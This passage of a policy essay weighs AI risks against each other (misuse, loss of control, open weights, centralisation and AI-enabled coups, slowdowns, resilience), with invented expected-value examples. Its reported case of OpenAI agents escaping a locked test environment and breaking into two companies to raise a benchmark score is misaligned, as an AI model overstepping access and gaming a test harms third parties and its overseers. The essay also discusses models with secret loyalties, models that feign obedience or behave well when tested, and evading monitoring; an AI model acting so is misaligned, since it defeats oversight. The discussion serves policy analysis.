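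The fourth step of the argument compares alignment with no alignment at all, but funders don't face that choice, because companies already train their models to be helpful, which customers pay for. A further grant for research on refusals or on detecting hidden goals might therefore add little to the risk of misuse, or even reduce it. The argument applies more strongly to a grant for new ways to control a model's behaviour precisely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that technical papers on alignment should briefly assess how others could misuse the technique, which would help funders tell these cases apart.

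Work on more familiar harms can also conflict with preventing a takeover. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of reducing how often models state falsehoods. People worried about misinformation will welcome this, but those worried about takeover may object because greater competence could also help a misaligned system deceive its overseers.

### Adding up a measure's effects

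Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment techniques could be worth using even if they always made misuse more likely. That depends on the size of the two effects. To compare them, a planner can list the risks that a measure affects, estimate each probability with and without the measure, and multiply the difference by the severity of the harm:

net benefit = sum over risks of (probability without the measure − probability with it) × severity.

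Suppose a measure cuts the probability of loss of control by a fifth but raises the probability of misuse from 20% to 25%. In the table, loss of control has a severity of 400 and misuse has a severity of 50, as in the invented example of the funder with 100 units of effort.

| | If loss of control starts at 5% | If loss of control starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls to 4%, a gain of 4 | Falls to 0.8%, a gain of 0.8 |
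| Misuse | Rises by 5 points, a cost of 2.5 | Rises by 5 points, a cost of 2.5 |
| Net benefit | +1.5 | −1.7 |

The sign changes where the gain equals the cost. If *p* is the starting probability of loss of control, this happens when

400 × 0.2 × p = 2.5, so p = 3.1%.

The fivefold disagreement about loss of control, which moved just over a third of that funder's budget, here determines whether the measure does good or harm. Someone who finds the 5% and 1% estimates equally credible would average them to 3%, and at 3% the measure does slightly more harm than good.

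The planner can also look for the turning point in the other estimates. If the probability of loss of control is 5%, the measure is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of misuse by less than 8 percentage points. A planner who is unsure whether the increase would be 2 points or 6 doesn't need to settle the question, because the measure is worthwhile either way.

It may also be possible to reduce the side effect. If monitoring kept the rise in misuse to 1 point, the added harm would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, and the measure would be worthwhile even with loss of control at 1%. The cost of monitoring would also have to be counted.

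The method's reliability depends on how complete the list of risks is, because leaving a risk out amounts to assuming that the measure doesn't affect it. "Misuse" is also too broad a category for some decisions, because a measure can make misuse by criminals less likely but misuse by governments or company executives more likely.

### Open weights and nonproliferation

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it and retrain it. **Nonproliferation** means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by banning developers from publishing weights, controlling exports of advanced chips or requiring licences to build powerful models.

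A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, close a criminal's account and fix a weak safeguard. It can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

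Open weights also affect the risk of losing control of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander points out that nobody can permanently align a model that anyone can retrain. But he thinks open models pose a limited threat of takeover, because they trail the best closed models by about six months and will probably continue to do so. The House Homeland Security Committee says a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. But the gap in its own example is five months, which suggests the lead has not shrunk much. A lead of either length protects people only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

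In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, and one of their two main reasons is that they expect it to fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh surveillance, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule.

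Their other reason is that nonproliferation creates dangers even where it works. It leaves the market to a few companies, and if thousands of applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce may also neglect its other defences and be badly prepared if someone steals a model or a safety technique fails. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to find such failures.

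Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They consider that scenario speculative and recommend cautiously promoting open models while being ready to change course. Since a government cannot undo a release, their argument is stronger for models with modest abilities, because a bad decision to release one does limited damage.

### The American dispute of 2026

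Both sides' arguments featured in a dispute that began in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, opposed restrictions in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace or recall, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

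Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied three days later that the company had never called for a ban. He wants controls on chip exports, action against the large-scale copying of American models' abilities, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disagrees that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence might take years to develop and distribute.

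He and the signatories could each be right about a different threat. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send customers a fix within days, but no one can vaccinate a population that fast. Assessors may therefore need to estimate the effect of open weights on misuse separately for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing a model's abilities in each field before release would help them do this.

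Both sides have money at stake. Open models broaden demand for Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Closed laboratories would benefit from stricter scrutiny of their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as presidential adviser David Sacks call this potential regulatory capture, in which companies turn safety rules to their own advantage.

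The government has mostly favored open models, at least American ones. In August, the White House exempted them from its plan for voluntary testing before release (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open models could lose their exemption if they make a leap in ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The plan therefore assumes that someone will notice such a leap in time, even though developers can't correct a mistake in an open model after release.

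Chinese models face more pressure. The House report recommends banning them from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have also discussed making companies disclose that they use them.

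These measures address American dependence on China more than misuse. Amodei points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A broad ban would also be expensive. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per unit of text. In August, 60% of the American traffic on one service that connects customers to AI models went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

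### One project or several

Nonproliferation taken to its limit would leave a country with a single AI project. Rival laboratories would no longer race each other, and the project could invest more in safety research and better guard its models against foreign spies or an AI system trying to copy itself elsewhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts these safety advantages but argues that centralization could make it much easier for a small group to seize power.

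Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed human experts and could control robots would remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the next generation they helped build. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI with extraordinary abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

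A single project would make all of this harder to prevent. No outside group would know enough about its methods to find a secret loyalty, and the project's AI auditors might share it. Other developers would have no comparable systems to monitor the project's. Without competitors, the project would have less commercial reason to share its best models. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

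In an invented example, centralizing AI development in a single project cuts the probability of loss of control from 5% to 4% but raises that of a lasting seizure of power from 2% to 3%. Both probabilities change by one percentage point, so centralization helps overall only if loss of control is the worse outcome. With severities of 400 for loss of control and 200 for a seizure of power, the net benefit is 4 − 2 = 2. Someone who considers a seizure of power worse than loss of control, and assigns it 500, gets 4 − 5 = −1. If safeguards halved the increase in the risk of a seizure of power, centralization would be worthwhile as long as the severity assigned to that outcome was below 800.

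Forethought proposes three groups of safeguards. The first sets rules. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into a model, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. The second is technical. Independent auditors should search models for secret loyalties, and security should hold even against a company's top executives. The third spreads power among several actors, for example by buying military AI from more than one project and giving legislators, courts and outside experts enough information to intervene.

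If a government centralises AI development anyway, Forethought recommends a public-private partnership over nationalisation. It also recommends letting several organisations sell access to the project's models, and having the legislature, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project.

Sharing powerful AI with more people does not always increase the danger. If one person has sole access to a dangerous ability, the risk of a coup is very high. If everyone has it, terrorists do too. Forethought looks for a point between these extremes that depends on the ability:

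- Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, which should not spread widely.
- People who protect critical computer systems should get advanced hacking abilities before anyone else.
- Auditors and a project's own employees should have access to AI that does AI research, so that they can detect secret loyalties.
- The public should usually have access to AI that gives strategic advice, because this would stop one group from gaining a decisive advantage.

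A leader who is about to seize power could abolish the safeguards. Forethought concedes this for many of them, but expects some to last because other powerful people would resist their removal. It also thinks that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. That is plausible, but the safeguards would be weakest against a determined head of state, who is also one of the people most able to stage such a coup. Forethought advises against centralization unless other risks make it necessary.

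Forethought also weakens the claim that misuse on this scale requires an aligned system. A leader could attempt a coup with AI that only seems obedient, and the coup might succeed before the system took power for itself. Failed alignment could then lead to both catastrophes. Only an obviously disobedient system would be likely to deter a plotter.

### What slower deployment costs and whom it protects

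Slowing AI down also has mixed effects, which depend on whether development or deployment slows. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people signed a letter, organised by employees of leading AI companies, asking the American government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Slower development could give researchers more time to prevent loss of control, but it would not help someone whose job an existing model can do. Slower deployment in workplaces would help that person, but it would do little to reduce the risks from powerful models that a laboratory uses internally.

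Slower development could also concentrate power, depending on who ran the slowdown. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that a managed slowdown could make the few leading companies indispensable, because governments would rely on them to define the dangers and write the rules.

Slower deployment protects workers whose jobs AI would otherwise take, because it gives them more time to retrain or reach retirement. It may also protect established firms from new competitors. But it harms customers who would have paid less, businesses that would have produced more, and anyone who would have got a better service. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if public agencies adopt AI too slowly, private companies may take over basic government functions with less accountability.

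Suppose a year of faster deployment would bring customers and firms $100 billion and cost displaced workers $30 billion. A one-year delay would then give up a net $70 billion. If each dollar the workers lose counts four times as much because they are poorer, their loss counts as $120 billion and delay is better. Delay becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds about 3.3.

A government could also allow the faster deployment and tax the gains to pay the workers $30 billion. The workers would lose no income, and everyone else would still be $70 billion better off. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of compensation, along with stronger social safety nets. But workers have good reason to prefer a delay if they doubt the payments will arrive.

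### How one risk feeds another

A measure can also change a risk indirectly. When companies or countries race to build the best AI, each has a reason to cut back on anything that slows it down, including security. Poor security makes a model's weights easier to steal, so a race that starts as a safety problem can lead to misuse by a thief, who can retrain the model as freely as its designers could.

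Suppose that racing raises the chance that someone steals a dangerous model from 5% to 20%. Large-scale misuse has a 40% chance of happening after a theft and a 10% chance otherwise. Its overall probability is then

- without racing: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11.5%
- with racing: 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 16%.

With a severity of 50, the extra 4.5 percentage points add 2.25 to the expected loss. A planner who treated racing only as a cause of loss of control would leave this out and undervalue any agreement that slowed the race.

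Misuse can make loss of control more likely. If a cyberattack starts a conflict, for instance, armies may rush to deploy autonomous weapons before testing them properly. Similarly, in one of Forethought's coup scenarios, tension with a rival leads a country to deploy military robots quickly, without settling whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

Job losses can also increase the risk of a coup. Forethought cites research linking social upheaval to coups and to the gradual dismantling of democratic checks, and it lists mass job loss as one way AI could cause such upheaval.

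Nobody has measured how much AI-related unemployment would raise the risk of a coup, but even a small increase could matter. In the example of faster deployment, the net gain was $70 billion. If a lasting dictatorship would do $10 trillion of harm, the resulting turmoil would cancel that gain by raising the chance of such a dictatorship by 0.7 percentage points.

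## Measures that help under several risk models, and when to take them

Some measures against one AI risk do not worsen the others. A **robust measure** helps, or does no harm, under several risk models, so people can support it without first agreeing on how AI will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, urge policymakers to prefer such measures. They add a separate condition, that people with very different values can accept the measure. For example, reading everyone's chatbot conversations might reduce misuse under every risk model, but many citizens would reasonably refuse it.

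The table shows invented net benefits for three measures, after subtracting their costs.

| Measure | AI stays normal | AI becomes uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | 1 | 4 |
| Publishing all model weights | 6 | −30 |
| An international halt to AI development | −20 | 40 |

Only incident reporting is robust, so a government can adopt it without estimating how likely the uncontrollable world is. It needs that estimate for the other two measures, because publishing all weights is better than doing nothing only if the probability is below about 17%, and the halt is better only if the probability is above about 33%.

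A measure that helps under several risk models can still be a poor use of resources. A leaflet about AI scams may do a little good under every model but take up staff time that could do more good elsewhere, so the planner still has to compare the marginal benefits of different measures.

### Four groups of resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor's main candidate is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, while liability and resilience deal with harm that occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are hard to establish before people use the systems. Resilience still takes preparation. It should limit the damage when something goes wrong and make damage less likely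 after a shock such as the theft of a powerful model.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- Protecting society broadly, including the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy. Many shocks besides AI threaten these.
- Building the capacity that other defences need, through research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and international cooperation.
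- Setting up direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They call all but the last group "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI becomes. They favour spreading AI more widely only cautiously, and doing so could backfire if AI became a superintelligence.

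Incident reporting is useful to people with different views of AI risk. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped would learn which products fail, someone who sees it as normal technology would learn where staff trust it too much, and someone who fears loss of control would learn how often agents get past restrictions. The Australian government did not learn of the June intrusion into its Medicare portal until September. A duty to report within days would have helped it whichever of these views it held. Whistleblower protection is similarly useful, because an employee might reveal fraud, a suppressed safety test or a secret loyalty built into a model.

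Measures called "no regret" can still do some harm. Attackers can learn from detailed incident reports which methods work. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI could put unreliable agents into hospitals and power companies and eliminate some jobs there. Most of these problems depend on how a government designs the measure, so agreement on a heading such as "incident reporting" leaves important design questions open.

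In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the RAND Corporation, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience. He expects accidents to become routine as companies put fast, unpredictable agents into systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. On this view, a country should care about the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

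Suppose one country obtains powerful AI first and gains 10 units a year from it but loses 6 to such incidents. A rival starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 4. The leader accumulates 4 units a year and the rival 6, so the rival catches up six years after the leader started. Jackson argues that resilience becomes more valuable as incidents become more severe and spread more easily. His scenarios stop short of human extinction, and they leave out how gains and losses are distributed within a country, where a worker who loses a job to AI may see none of the net benefit.

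### Five pillars on a foundation

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a broader programme of five "pillars", all built on government expertise. The government would need permanent technical staff, outside specialists whom agencies can call in during a crisis, and the ability to test advanced models without relying on their developers. The design follows the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and a disaster happens when the holes line up.

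| Pillar | Examples | Weakness the federation acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and early warning | Realistic tests, monitoring after release, tracking how far AI automates AI research | Indicators are useless if nobody acts on them |
| Governing the technology | Limits on advanced chips, protection of model weights, published safety plans | Users can bypass controls, and open models spread without them |
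| Governing deployment | Independent review of high-risk uses, audit logs, tested fallback procedures | A human overseer can become a rubber stamp |
| Favouring defence | Early access for defenders, AI that finds software flaws, screening of DNA orders | Limits on access delay beneficial uses |
| Resilience | Backup systems, outbreak response, crisis exercises, emergency shutdown | Officials may use it as an excuse to tolerate preventable dangers |

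The value of each pillar depends on how AI develops. If AI is mostly hype, the federation would prioritise evidence, careful purchasing and limits on inappropriate use. If AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate on testing systems before high-stakes use and on how people work with them. If AI is becoming an autonomous power, many of the same measures become more urgent, and tracking the automation of AI research serves as a warning of a sudden jump in ability. A government could therefore keep one programme and move money between its parts as evidence arrives.

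The programme overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies on expertise, transparency, incident reporting and early warning. But it would also restrict advanced chips and, by default, give only trusted defenders access to the most dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor class such controls as nonproliferation, which they largely reject because they think it is unenforceable and creates single points of failure. The federation's own list of measures that several camps could support is much shorter: better testing, more transparency and more capable government agencies.

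Neither list does much about economic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention fair labour markets and, elsewhere, stronger safety nets. The federation would track AI's effect on employment but has no pillar for people who lose their jobs. Better unemployment insurance is an obvious candidate for a robust measure. It pays out whether people lose work because of AI, interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic, and it costs comparatively little if the job losses never come.

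### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Readers saw the essay and the scenario as opposites. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, included a section on why a middle ground was hard to find. Yet in November they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

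The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, grew out of a workshop in July 2025. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Their main disagreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that the world will not be normal if someone builds and deploys it within a decade.

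They also agree on a good deal of policy:

- Alignment remains unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end.
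- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The remaining differences are large. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back. The two groups also disagree about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on other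 ways of controlling AI, which the *AI 2027* authors expect to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

Part of this agreement depends on timing. Two people can support the same audits for the next three years while expecting to disagree afterwards. Their short-term agreement is still useful to a minister who has to pass a law this year. Both sides also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Someone worried mainly about job loss might dispute that, and nobody representing displaced workers signed the statement.

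In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals instead of particular measures. They argue that any good outcome requires a world in which people keep meaningful influence alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Most people in the debate could accept both conditions, but would still have to agree on how to meet them.

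### Whether "speculative" risks can wait

The agreement did not settle an earlier debate about which dangers deserve attention now. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They regard nuclear war as different because its probability reflects how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to resolve it.

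In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project rejected this distinction because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also settle much of that question. The test would also rule out some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns, since nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust.

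The reply mainly objects to how people use the category. The AI Futures Project accuses its opponents of assuming that someone who is uncertain enough should act as though there were no danger. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" answered that the world rarely changes so fast and that predicting a global pandemic required several unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late.

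Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend ignoring loss of control, and they expect defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity, to protect against misaligned AI too. The coronavirus is also a favourable example for the AI Futures Project, because earlier pandemics had happened and case numbers were already rising. Its members anticipate the objection that they chose a warning that came true over a false alarm, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet, and reply that they only want people to use the best available judgement. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on a danger that may never materialise.

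The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents", since both sides support transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagree about trade-offs. When a measure would help against an AI takeover but slow the economy or limit freedom, the AI Futures Project wants governments to weigh it as a response to what may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

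### The case against extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out what they would avoid in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects have been normal so far but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features:

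- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but that nobody has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is mild, and export controls on chips have been called modest. Licensing every new model would be far more extraordinary.

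The essay's evidence is mostly historical. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened a defence that almost everyone now uses. The essay also mentions an opposite case, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite led Americans to accept more surveillance by the FBI.

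The essay's explanation of why governments neglect resilience is also a reason to doubt that they will adopt its proposal. Resilience requires a legislature to pass laws and budgets, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. The executive alone can order restrictions on a few AI companies, and such an order places the burden on the firms that created the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is poor at the slower work of resilience. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

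They predicted that a government that failed to invest in resilience would have to take harsher measures later. Within weeks, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for a time (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials acted because of what the models could do, and the burden fell on developers instead of attackers. Whether this was an overreaction depends on what people would have done with the models, which nobody can now observe.

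### Whether agreed measures are strong enough

Requiring that a measure do no harm under any model tends to exclude the most powerful measures, because the strongest protection against a superintelligence would mean giving up something valuable if AI is a normal technology. In the table of invented benefits, someone who gives the uncontrollable world a 50% probability expects 2.5 units of benefit from incident reporting and 10 from the international halt. The halt is better once that probability passes about 37%. Someone as pessimistic about extinction as Krueger has good reason to find a list of robust measures inadequate.

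Many of the agreed measures also do not prevent harm by themselves. An audit can show that a model is dangerous, and a whistleblower can reveal that a company is hiding it, but somebody then has to delay or withdraw the model.

The AI Futures Project doubts that the remaining defences would work against a much more capable opponent. It cites computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies also try to ensure that their employees are loyal, because no computer security can fully protect them from a disloyal one. By analogy, control measures suit an early period when AI is near human level, and they give people time to find better solutions. The AI Futures Project accepts that control measures might work indefinitely if AI stays as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

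The same doubt applies to layered defences. Suppose each of five layers misses 30% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only

0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or 0.24%,

get through all five. If the same weakness opens every layer, 30% get through. An intelligent attacker or AI system will look for such a weakness, so the layers probably provide less protection against it than against accidents.

Supporters of robust measures can answer that these do not rule out stronger ones. The agreed measures would help to provide the inspectors, technical experts and trusted channels between governments that a halt would need. This answer fails if the easy measures use up the available political effort. For example, a parliament that has just passed a law on incident reporting may feel that it has dealt with AI for the next five years. But the answer does suggest preparing the strong measures that people cannot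 yet agree to use, and deciding later whether to use them.

### The proposal to prepare a slowdown

**Option value** is the value of being able to act later, when more is known. A traveller buys it by paying extra for a refundable ticket, but the extra money is wasted if the reason to cancel becomes clear only after the refund period ends. Similarly, a government that waits for evidence about AI may get it too late to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore tells officials to ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in, and whether they can collect it faster.

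In the 2026 letter, employees of leading AI companies apply this reasoning to automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI. On 21 July, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that society might need time to "harden" against new abilities.

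The letter appeared soon after this disclosure. Its signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they are asking to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace now.

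AI laboratories deciding whether to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that all slow down rather than all race, but each gains customers and prestige by going faster whatever the others do, so all of them race. Rivals will believe a promise to slow down only if they can check it, so much of the proposed work concerns verification, meaning ways to confirm what others are doing with their computing power.

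Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, but The Decoder found that the signatories disagree about what they want. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult. People with opposing views can easily sign a request for an option because they don't have to agree on when to use it.

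The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter and found real support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect this by 2028, and a simple forecast by the evaluator METR is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one Anthropic project on an open safety problem, AI models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

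The claim that automation would be dangerous rests on weaker evidence. IFP names three plausible dangers: new abilities that help attackers before defenders can respond, models that escape their developers' monitoring, and a company whose internal AI is far ahead of everyone else's. IFP thinks that whether slowing down is the right response depends on how governments do it.

IFP proposes an "if-then" rule. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A laboratory that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work, or to providing existing AI to more people. Even with the rule, AI might improve much faster than it does today. People who expect different futures can accept such a rule, because those who think the threshold is out of reach also expect the rule never to take effect.

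For the near term, IFP would choose only measures that

- target serious and irreversible harms
- do little to slow the spread of existing AI
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never appears
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP lists 23 recommendations that it believes pass. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it, and joint guidelines with China. IFP also argues that preparation would make a panicked response, such as a ban on new data centres after a serious incident, less likely.

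Some of the 23 measures are less robust than others. Seven aim to extend America's lead, for instance through tighter chip controls and more electricity for data centres. A lead gives American laboratories time to be careful, but they may not use it that way, and more electricity could equally speed up the research that worries the signatories. Favouring the rapid spread of existing AI would also not help workers whose jobs it can already do, and could leave them worse off.

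### When an option is worth its price

Suppose there is a 20% chance that automated AI research becomes dangerous. Slowing it down costs 8 and, if the danger is real, avoids a loss of 20. Building the capacity to slow down costs 1. Compared with doing nothing, slowing down now is worth

0.2 × 20 − 8 = −4.

Building the capacity and using it only after a warning is worth

0.2 × (20 − 8) − 1 = 1.4,

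provided that a warning always comes in time. If it comes in time with probability *q*, the value is 2.4*q* − 1, which is above zero only if *q* is more than about 42%.

| Chance of a timely warning | Slow down now | Do nothing | Build the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | −4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 42% | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −4 | 0 | −0.5 |

False alarms reduce the value further. If a mistaken warning leads to a slowdown in a fifth of the cases where there is no danger, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.28, which cancels almost all of the 1.4. A government that slowed AI research to protect a favoured company would cause the same kind of loss. Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of a permanent expansion of government power is therefore a reason to set thresholds in advance and make them hard to change for political convenience.

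A larger avoidable loss makes the capacity more valuable but waiting less attractive. If that loss is 200 instead of 20, building the capacity is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a timely warning exceeds about 3%. But slowing down now is worth 0.2 × 200 − 8 = 32, and waiting for the warning is better only if the chance of getting it in time is above 86%. Someone concerned about extinction could therefore find the letter too timid. But if the signatories are right that the tools do not yet exist, that person would still have to build them first.

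The calculation also shows why transparency and the capacity to act are more valuable together. Raising the chance of a timely warning from 40% to 70% adds 2.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 to the value of the capacity. Without the capacity, a warning is worth nothing in this example because nobody can respond to it.

Nobody knows how likely a timely warning of loss of control is. Encouragingly, one warning came before anyone had built a system able to take over, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. But the federation notes that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous one might behave well until release. Measurements can also conflict, and a warning may be no use if experts dispute it for a year. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup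 as of August 2026, according to IFP.

The time left to respond after a warning depends on how fast AI progresses. If the warning comes when AI has reached a quarter of the dangerous level of some ability, and that ability doubles every four months, governments have eight months to respond. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, they have two months, and an international agreement would have to be almost complete before the warning came.

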